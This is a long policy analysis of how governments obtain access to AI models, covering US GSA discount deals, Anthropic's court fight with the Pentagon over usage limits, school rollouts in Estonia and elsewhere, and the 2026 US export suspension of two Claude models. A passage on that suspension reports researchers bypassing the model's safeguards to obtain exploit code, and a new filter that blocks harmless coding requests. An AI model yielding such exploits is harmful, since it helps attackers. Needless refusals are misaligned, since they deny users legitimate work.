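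An agency will find it hard to predict its costs from its number of users. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* quotes Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, who warns that "a small group of power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. Gartner, another research firm, has complained that vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits because costs "can grow quickly". A limit protects the budget, but the agency must ration the service in a busy month.

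A percentage discount also leaves the supplier free to change the list price. GSA promises agencies "stable, discounted pricing", but its announcement sets a percentage and gives no price per token. If OpenAI charged 50% more for its next model, agencies would pay 50% more too. They would likewise pay less if prices per token fell, as they have tended to do.

An agency may get more dependable service by paying per token than by paying a flat $1, because the supplier then earns money from extra use. At a flat $1, the supplier loses money on every extra question, and if it is short of chips it has reason to slow the service or restrict the best models. The lack of a minimum order also benefits the agency, since the supplier bears the risk that nobody uses the product.

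### The break with Anthropic

For six months after August 2025, the main uncertainty about the Claude offer was what would happen when it ended, but then the government turned against Anthropic.

The quarrel was about Anthropic's limits on how its models can be used. The company had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic said in a court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance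 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* reports that the government also removed Anthropic from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, the set of pre-negotiated contracts through which agencies had been buying Claude for a dollar.

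Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. His department ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law defines such a risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge ruled that a company enforcing limits on use in good faith did not fit that definition. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes.

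The other law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

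Control over updates also mattered to the court. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the special version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority still considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send new versions. Any buyer of a hosted model faces the same risk, as does a buyer that holds a copy but relies on the developer for updates.

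Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority's reading would presumptively cover every government contractor. That worry is fair, since every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Defense Department's concern is also reasonable, because a military that has built a model into its operations needs to know beforehand what the model will refuse to do. On 18 November the administration urged the full court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless Anthropic wins, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

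The ruling does not apply to civilian agencies. GSA was offering Claude again by September, and its October agreement with Anthropic covers more governments than the original. Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local bodies now use Claude, and weekly use of its government version has grown about eightfold since February, the month of the break. Anthropic's figures do not suggest that the dispute did lasting damage to its civilian business.

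Even so, an agency that had built its work around Claude in February had six months left on its offer when the president ordered it to stop using the model. The published end date did not protect the agency's access, because its own government had ended it. A recipient state could lose access in the same way if a new government quarrelled with the supplier.

### The government's standard terms

A week after the break, GSA published a draft clause for its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have settled the dispute in the government's favour. It would have required contractors to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the systems from refusing requests because of a company's "discretionary policies". But the draft did not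 require companies to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals trained into the model might have survived even though bans in a usage policy would have lapsed.

After companies objected, GSA pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose in its June 2026 version, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower wording. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and handles government data directly.

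Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that the clause prevails where it conflicts with a company's terms of service. A supplier therefore can't undo GSA's rules by changing its online terms. This priority overrides a supplier's limit on use only if something in the clause contradicts that limit.

The rules on data are the firmest part. The government owns what its staff enter into the model, what the model produces, and anything the contractor builds specially for the government, while the contractor keeps ownership of the underlying model. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that the contractor may not train models on government data without express permission, must keep that data separate from other customers' data, and must normally delete it when the contract ends.

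The terms on continuity are weaker. In March GSA wanted companies to make a "reasonable effort" to let agencies run an old model and its successor side by side for 30 days before retiring the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. The final clause gives a contractor seven days to report a change that makes the model materially less accurate, more biased or less safe (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). An agency that has tuned its software to one model needs time to test the next, which a report of a change does not provide.

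The government, by contrast, may suspend its use of a model "at any time". The June draft had allowed this only until the contractor fixed the problem. Federal contracts for commercial products normally also let the government cancel for its own convenience, and require the supplier to keep working during a dispute. The duty to keep working gives an agency far more protection than Britain has under its memoranda, though it lasts only as long as the contract.

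If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor can also owe the agency the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. That cap is $100,000 on a $400,000 order and would be 25 cents on a one-dollar order.

The developer may not be the party that owes the money. Only Carahsoft sold Anthropic's one-dollar offer, and GSA's clause makes the prime contractor, which can be a reseller, responsible for compliance. A reseller can refund a payment or find another product, but it has no copy of Claude to run if Anthropic stops supplying the model.

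### Cheap trial or costly habit

Laura Stanton, the GSA official in charge of these purchases, said agencies had wanted to try AI "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". That is a good reason for a nominal price, because officials can find out whether a tool helps their work before they write a specification or spend much public money. At these prices, an agency can try five suppliers' products for a few dollars.

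GSA also points to savings from OneGov. It credited the strategy with $1.1 billion in its first year and expected $1.5 billion by the end of 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Inks OneGov Deal With CORAS for Agentic AI Capabilities*. By September the reported total had reached $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI agreements that gave about 3.5 million federal employees access. In late October GSA raised the AI figure to $1.6 billion.

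GSA does not explain in its announcements how it calculates the savings. The spokesperson's example suggests one method, multiplying the old price by the number of users and subtracting what the agency paid. September's figure comes to $400 per employee, roughly twice the old price of ChatGPT Enterprise, so GSA may be counting several products for each person.

If that is the method, it probably overstates the savings, because agencies would not have bought a subscription for everyone at full price. If the agency with 1,000 employees in the earlier example would have paid for only 100 of them, it would have spent $19,100. The deal would then have saved it $19,099, but the calculation would give $190,999. The other 900 employees may have found the access useful, but providing it didn't save the agency any money.

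Savings from a percentage discount need even more careful interpretation, because they grow with spending. Anthropic estimates that its new agreement could save the government $1 billion. At a 40% discount, agencies that had been paying a dollar would have to spend $1.5 billion, on usage with a list price of $2.5 billion, to save that much.

Critics of the nominal prices expected this. Constellation Research observed in *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) that both companies were betting on profitable contracts later. Once an agency depends on one product, the supplier can charge more without losing the customer. A year later, FedScoop described agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing".

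Agencies' purchases since then show some sign of this. In October the health department announced that it intended to award a contract for Claude without competition, according to Nextgov reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). The department may have sound technical reasons, but a supplier would hope for a purchase without rival bids after offering a cheap trial.

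The objection to below-cost pricing is about competitors more than agencies. A dollar can't cover the cost of serving thousands of people for a year, and a start-up without rich investors can't match that price. Under American competition law, a low price is illegal only if it is below cost and the seller is likely to recover its losses later by charging more. Such a recovery would be hard to show here while Google, xAI and Perplexity still sell to agencies for less than fifty cents.

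Those rival offers are also the best evidence that lock-in has not gone far. An agency that dislikes its ChatGPT bill can move its staff to Gemini until February 2027 for $0.47. Moving a system built on OpenAI's interface would be much harder. GSA's clause helps a little because it includes data portability requirements (Legal 500, *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). An agency can take its documents and records with it, but it would still have to retrain its staff and retest its software with the new model.

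### Verdicts on the ten terms

The verdicts cover the metered agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, read together with GSA's final clause.

| Term | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | Offered | The prime contractor is answerable, though it may be a reseller and not the developer |
| Beneficiary | Offered | Federal, state, local and tribal governments may buy |
| Service | Offered as named products; vague on versions | The agreements cover ChatGPT and Claude models, with no published right to a particular one |
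| Quantity | Vague | Agencies have no minimum to buy, and the suppliers have announced no minimum capacity |
| Price | Offered as a discount | Agencies get 50% or 40% off, but GSA has announced no fixed price per token |
| Duration | Offered | The discounts run until December 2028 for OpenAI and January 2029 for Anthropic |
| Conditions | Offered on data; vague on permitted uses | GSA's clause sets the data rules; the Anthropic dispute over limits on use is still in court |
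| Suspension | Offered to the government; vague for suppliers | The government may stop using a model at any time; the announcements do not cover suspension by the supplier |
| Remedy | Offered in part | A contractor at fault can owe removal costs, up to 25% of the order |
| Publication | Offered for the clause and discounts; vague for the rest | GSA has published both, but the OneGov agreements themselves are known from announcements |

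## National education rollouts: access for a defined population

GSA's metered agreements specify which governments may buy, but not how many people will use the models. Education deals usually give the number of users, because a ministry knows how many pupils and teachers it has. These deals come closest to entitling a countable group of people to a named product, and Estonia's is the best documented.

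### Estonia's AI Leap

In *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025), the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research promised free access to leading AI applications for 3,000 teachers and 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 from September 2025. The programme, called AI Leap, was to expand to vocational schools and the new grade 10 in its second year, adding 38,000 pupils and 2,000 teachers.

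A foundation set up by the state and private backers runs AI Leap and signs the contracts with suppliers. The ministry and private partners, including the telecoms company Telia, split the first year's €4 million budget equally, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written partly with AI. The budget works out to about €160 for each of some 25,000 pupils and teachers, but it also covers training and research.

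In Estonia, teachers have had free premium ChatGPT and Google Gemini accounts since August 2025. Pupils use an app called ITI, which OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu adapted from ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's education edition. Its designers deliberately restricted its behaviour because they want it to guide pupils towards an answer instead of supplying one. In ERR News' *AI Leap project lead*, an interviewer describes asking ITI for the novelist Eduard Vilde's pen names and getting questions about the purpose of the request. It is unclear which of OpenAI's models pupils are entitled to.

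Estonian pupils got the app in late January 2026, almost five months late. Schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until an amendment in December 2025. A state with a guarantee of access might likewise have to change its laws before it could use the service.

The safeguards are unusually specific. OpenAI may not train its models on pupils' conversations. Ivo Visak, the foundation's head, explained in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that a recent law treats these conversations as private correspondence, so teachers cannot read them without the pupil's consent. He added that the data stay in Europe. The app should recognise signs of distress and direct pupils to Estonian support services. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for its behaviour, and the team adjusts the app when it does not meet them.

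The foundation negotiated with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and planned to test Gemini and ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to AI Leap's *For whom and when*. It ended up working with OpenAI and Google. If one company withdrew, teachers would still have the other's product, but pupils would need a new version of ITI.

### Take-up and learning

*TI-hüpe programm 2025/26* (Visak, 2026) compares the programme's targets with its results. By May 2026 the foundation had invited 19,674 pupils to use the app. About 63% of them (12,417) had opened an account, against a target of 80%. That month 5,705 pupils used it, or 46% of those with accounts, against a target of 60%. Uptake was somewhat higher among teachers. Of the 5,174 invited, 3,895 had opened ChatGPT accounts and 2,113 used them that month.

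Weekly use by pupils does not seem to have grown. Apolitical reports that 7,700 pupils had accounts in March and just under half used them each week, or fewer than 3,850. Late in 2026, after the programme had expanded to all of upper secondary school and to vocational schools, ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* put the number at about 3,200. The two counts may define a user differently. The foundation considers 3,200 a solid result for a trial.

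In a survey with only 182 respondents, pupils rated ITI 3.07 out of 5, against a target of 4.2. Their main complaint was that it asked too many questions, and some preferred ordinary ChatGPT. These ratings do not show that the app teaches badly. Jaan Aru, who leads the research on its effects, argues in Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* that pupils learn better with a tool that makes them think step by step, even if they like it less.

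Aru's team is testing this in a randomised controlled trial with Stanford University and OpenAI. The study has more than 9,000 participants and combines chat logs with standardised tests and measures of motivation, persistence and study habits. The researchers expect results by the end of 2026. Until then, as Visak wrote in *Ivo Visak*, an article for the public broadcaster ERR, the usage data are not evidence that ITI has improved learning.

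The trial has two likely weaknesses. OpenAI is helping to study its own product, although the university leads the work. The researchers will also struggle to find a comparison group that does not use AI, because 64% to 90% of Estonian students already used tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork before the programme began.

### Changing supplier in 2027

Estonia's agreement with OpenAI expires in February 2027. The foundation has invited bids to continue ITI from March 2027 until August 2028, for at most €2 million before tax. The winner must initially provide accounts for at least 20,000 pupils and 10,000 teachers, and be able to serve 42,000 pupils and 19,000 teachers. The maximum price, which includes adaptations and support, comes to about €3.70 a month per user at the initial minimum, or €1.80 at full scale.

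OpenAI's rivals thus have a chance to take over a service it helped design, on terms Estonia has set. The new supplier may not train models on users' data, and the app must work in Estonian. But if the award slips by a month or two and OpenAI does not extend its agreement, pupils could lose the app in the middle of the school year. It is also unclear whether users could move their saved conversations to a new supplier.

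The foundation had commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to study such risks. According to AI Leap, the experts identified 12, including that a supplier could raise its prices, the service could fail, or an outside company's app could convey values that conflict with Estonia's. They also warned that an app built on Estonia's own infrastructure might be worse and less secure than a foreign cloud service. Estonia can reduce its dependence on OpenAI fairly easily by holding a tender, but would find it harder to do without foreign suppliers altogether.

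The Innovator's *Focus On AI* cites press reports of experiments in Turkey and the Netherlands in which some pupils came to depend on a language model and, once they lost it, did worse than classmates who had never used one. A recipient should therefore plan for the end of a school programme before it begins.

### Greece, Kazakhstan, El Salvador and Iceland

Greece began with a pilot in 20 selected public schools, under a memorandum that the education ministry, OpenAI and the Onassis Foundation, a Greek philanthropy, signed in September 2025 (Carassava, *Greece Partners with OpenAI to Bring AI Tools to Public Schools*). Teachers get ChatGPT Edu accounts with what OpenAI calls its "latest models". The Onassis Foundation leads the implementation, so a teacher who loses access may have to deal with the foundation as well as the ministry and OpenAI. The public terms do not specify what happens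 to the accounts after the pilot.

Kazakhstan's deal has firmer numbers. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education* records a commitment to provide educators and staff with at least 165,000 licences a year for three years, again for ChatGPT Edu. Few access deals specify the product, quantity and period together.

Kazakhstan's government is not a party to the main supply agreement. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership* names the parties as OpenAI, the financial group Freedom Holding and Bilim Group, an education technology company. Freedom Holding sponsors the licences, so teachers pay nothing. If Freedom Holding stopped paying, the education ministry might have no contract to enforce. *Timur Turlov explained how OpenAI licenses will be distributed for Kazakhstan*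 reported in February 2026 that Turlov, the head of Freedom Holding, said the money for the 165,000 licences was in place, but that does not show how many teachers have used them. Teachers can build their own chatbots in ChatGPT Edu, and could lose them after three years if nobody renews the licences.

El Salvador's programme is the largest of the four and the least definite. xAI (2025) announced that it would deploy its Grok chatbot "over the next two years" in more than 5,000 public schools, reaching over a million students. That is about fifty times as many as Estonia's first group. The two years cover only Grok's introduction, so xAI could meet the schedule without keeping the service running afterwards. It is unclear which version of Grok pupils will get. Four months after the announcement, Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026)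 still described the school and student numbers as expectations.

Iceland promised much less and seems to have kept its promise. About 260 upper secondary and vocational teachers were to use the education edition of Anthropic's Claude from October 2025 to April 2026, while about 300 teachers of younger pupils used Gemini, according to *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education* by ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions. ETUCE later put participation at about 600 union members. Iceland's education directorate stressed that this was "only a pilot project", so teachers had no promise of access after April.

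### Malta's free subscription

Malta's offer of free ChatGPT Plus extends beyond schools to citizens and residents, including Maltese citizens abroad. Each person gets a one-year subscription after finishing a University of Malta course on AI. Enrolment requires a valid electronic identity account (Quartz, 2026). Plus ranks below OpenAI's more expensive Pro plan, so Malta did not promise the best service OpenAI sells. After the year, people would presumably have to pay to keep Plus unless Malta and OpenAI extend the offer.

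The table separates what each programme announced from what it is known to have delivered.

| Country | Version supplied | Announced | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | ITI, adapted from ChatGPT Edu, for pupils; premium ChatGPT and Gemini for teachers | 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers in the first year | 12,417 pupils and 3,895 teachers had opened ChatGPT-based accounts by May 2026 |
| Greece | ChatGPT Edu | A pilot in 20 schools | No clear public count |
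| Kazakhstan | ChatGPT Edu | At least 165,000 licences a year for three years | No clear public count of active users |
| El Salvador | Grok, version unclear | Over 1 million pupils in more than 5,000 schools | No clear public count |
| Iceland | Education edition of Claude; Gemini | About 560 teachers | About 600 participants |
| Malta | ChatGPT Plus | Every citizen or resident who finishes the course | No clear public count |

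Only Estonia has a clearly documented trial of the effect on learning. Iceland's figure counts participants, and the numbers for Kazakhstan and El Salvador are still mainly announcements.

### Why school deals are more specific

Education ministries can count their users in advance, so a licence for every user is easy to promise. Rules on children's data also give the parties reason to specify which company runs the app and what happens to users' conversations, since an official can hardly approve an app for 16-year-olds without knowing both.

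Suppliers can afford the promise because most users cost them little. In May 2026, fewer than a third of the Estonian pupils the foundation had invited used ITI at all, so a supplier can grant thousands of accounts and expect far fewer active users. As with the one-dollar offers, heavier use would raise the supplier's costs but not its income, so a guarantee would need to specify the amount of use as well as the number of accounts.

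The other reason for companies' generosity is that pupils may later become customers. Critics worry that schools are helping to build that market. Andra Siibak, a professor of media studies who worked on the Tartu risk assessment, warns against treating AI as a neutral technology that can fix almost any classroom problem (Siibak, 2026). Fotopoulou notes in *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom?* that the Greek agreement received little national media attention, which gives the public less chance to object before schools adopt a supplier's product.

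The evidence from Estonia supports only part of this worry. Most pupils already used commercial chatbots, so OpenAI did not need schools to reach them, and some who tried ITI went back to ordinary ChatGPT. The programme may change teachers' habits more than pupils'. In its spring survey of 880 teachers, 71% said they had changed homework because of AI and 68% said they had directed pupils to AI applications. If teachers write lesson plans around one product, the next tender could be less competitive, as might also happen after cheap trials in US agencies.

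Governments can limit this. The Estonian Human Development Report's *Estonia's education system in the winds of technological and legal change* (2026) recommends teaching transferable skills and how digital tools work, rather than how to use specific applications. Estonia and Iceland also gave teachers products from two companies, although in Iceland each group of teachers got only one. Suppliers still have a commercial motive, but that is not a reason to refuse the tools if they help pupils learn. Estonia's trial should provide better evidence of whether they do than the number of accounts.

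### Verdicts on the ten terms

The verdicts cover the five school programmes and Malta's subscription.

| Term | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | Vague | The suppliers' liability is not public; in Kazakhstan a private sponsor pays for the licences |
| Beneficiary | Offered | Each programme identifies its users by school, job, year group or citizenship |
| Service | Offered as named products; vague on models | Estonia, Greece and Kazakhstan have ChatGPT Edu, but no clear right to a particular model |
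| Quantity | Offered in accounts; vague on use | Kazakhstan has at least 165,000 licences a year, with no stated amount of use for each |
| Price | Offered to users in Estonia, Kazakhstan and Malta; vague for most buyers | Users pay nothing; Estonia has published a maximum price for its next contract |
| Duration | Offered in Estonia, Kazakhstan, Iceland and Malta; vague in Greece and El Salvador | The four have stated periods, but El Salvador's two years are a rollout schedule |
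| Conditions | Offered in Estonia and Malta; vague elsewhere | Estonia has published its main data rules, and Malta requires a course |
| Suspension | Vague | The public terms give no clear notice period or grounds for stopping |
| Remedy | Vague | No public commitment to compensation or replacement supply is clear |
| Publication | Vague | Most terms are known from announcements and press reports, not from the contracts |

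## How access was withdrawn in 2026

Few access deals give a clear notice period for ending the service. In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, then lifted the controls after 18 days. In September it reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from British testers, and in October it reportedly dropped the request.

### Eighteen days in June

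On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, so Anthropic released it to the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In export law a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff in California.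 Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone that night. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but he left the restrictions on Fable in place. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the whole directive ended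 on 30 June. Fable was available again the next day.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |

Glasswing's foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos when the order ended. They were still without it in July, and Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government to restore their access.

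The controls lasted 18 days (432 hours), or 4.9% of a year. Suppliers of business software often promise 99.9% availability, which allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year, so the controls lasted as long as about 49 years of permitted downtime. An annual percentage also doesn't show how long each interruption lasts. A tax office might be able to work around 432 hours spread evenly over a year, which is 71 minutes a day, but 18 days in a row could include the filing deadline.

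How much a customer lost depended on how easily it could switch to another model. Many could send the same work to Opus 4.8 and accept somewhat worse results. However, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check first whether their data rules, promises to clients and validation procedures allowed the substitute. The law firm also warned that the order restricting access mattered most for systems that automatically adopt a supplier's latest model. A recipient state with a right to the newest model would have the same problem, because a home state is most likely to restrict the newest models.

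### An "is-informed" letter

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can use such a letter to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS need not publish it or invite comments. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

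Applying export controls to a hosted model was new. Earlier controls covered things a seller hands over, such as chips. The Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have added model weights. Fable's users receive neither chips nor weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the supplier transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not yet have that power.

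Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order went well beyond those countries and applied equally to, for example, a hospital in Norway.

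Lawyers disagreed about whether this was enough. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer from Fable that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count. That argument supports controlling dangerous answers, but it supports banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot reliably stop those answers.

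The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Handing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the supplier "releases" it, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a release, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from one. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation would not turn every answer from Fable into an export.

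A court could not have ruled on whether the directive was lawful soon enough to help customers. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, but the department dropped the controls a week later, leaving little for a judge to stop. Anthropic had complied within hours because it faced criminal penalties if it did not. Foreign users therefore lost access for as long as the directive lasted, whether or not it was lawful.

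### Criteria, notice and remedy

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that the government acted without published criteria, without notice to users and, at first, without any exemption for allies. Most customers also had no contractual remedy. Even a customer promised 99.9% availability might have had no claim, since such promises commonly exclude interruptions the supplier can't prevent.

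Lutnick's letter set out how Anthropic could apply for a licence but gave its customers no procedure of their own, so they had to wait while the company negotiated. Anthropic's post announcing the return of Fable includes commitments to the US government, some of them new, on earlier access for official testers, faster reports of misuse, and computing power for joint research. A recipient state's access could likewise depend on a bargain between its supplier and the supplier's home state, in which the recipient had no say.

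The list attached to the second letter suggests a practical improvement. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, but it could tell whether an account belonged to a named organisation. A recipient state could register its ministries and schools with the supplier in advance, so that the home state could exempt them on the first day. The home state would still have to agree, and in June the approved organisations were all American.

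### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick acted because officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

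Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable denied an attacker very little. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

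Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they covered only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Officials may have worried more about what a variation on the technique could unlock, since Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a bypass that broad. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The bypass was evidently worth fixing, but this doesn't show that the government had to shut off a model worldwide to get it fixed.

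Some observers suspected a political motive, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's limits on military use. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But OpenAI faced restrictions too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company, even if they treated Anthropic more harshly.

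### Allied governments

The British government spent days lobbying for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. US officials indicated that they were more likely to relax the order for the whole world, as they then did with Fable. Britain had a memorandum with Anthropic and a close alliance with the United States, but it regained access to the model no sooner than anyone else.

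Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, points out that the order undercut the administration's own campaign to get other countries to adopt American AI. Chatham House (2026), in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, argues more broadly that international agreements on AI cannot work without the United States, but that its unpredictable policy makes them harder to reach.

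An article from the think tank CEPA goes further, claiming that European and Asian customers are turning to less erratic suppliers. Some may be, but governments have continued to sign deals with American companies. OpenAI announced its agreements with Abu Dhabi and Chile five months after the shutdown.

The longer-term effect may resemble what happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing access was alone enough to lead Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. However, almost no state can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, so few could respond to the June order in the same way.

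### A request about British testers

The second episode involved no export order. In late September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carries the Reuters summary. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

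A senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, published by Mint, quotes the official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government has a good reason to want its own systems fixed before more people can use it.

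The effect of the request is less clear. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, so it may have been following the White House's request or its own plan for a gradual release. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee earlier in September.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), also citing the Telegraph, adds that the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and would cover models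 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The request covered only testing before release, so it did not stop anyone in Britain from using released models. But even a short delay can amount to a refusal for testers, because the model may be released before they can test it. Google's non-binding promise of priority testing access would not have protected against such a request.

A guarantee that covered only export orders would not have applied to this episode either. OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably have refused the request lawfully, but would have risked angering a government that buys their products and can restrict their exports. To protect a recipient against informal pressure, the home state would have to promise not to ask a supplier to withhold the service, as well as not to order it to.

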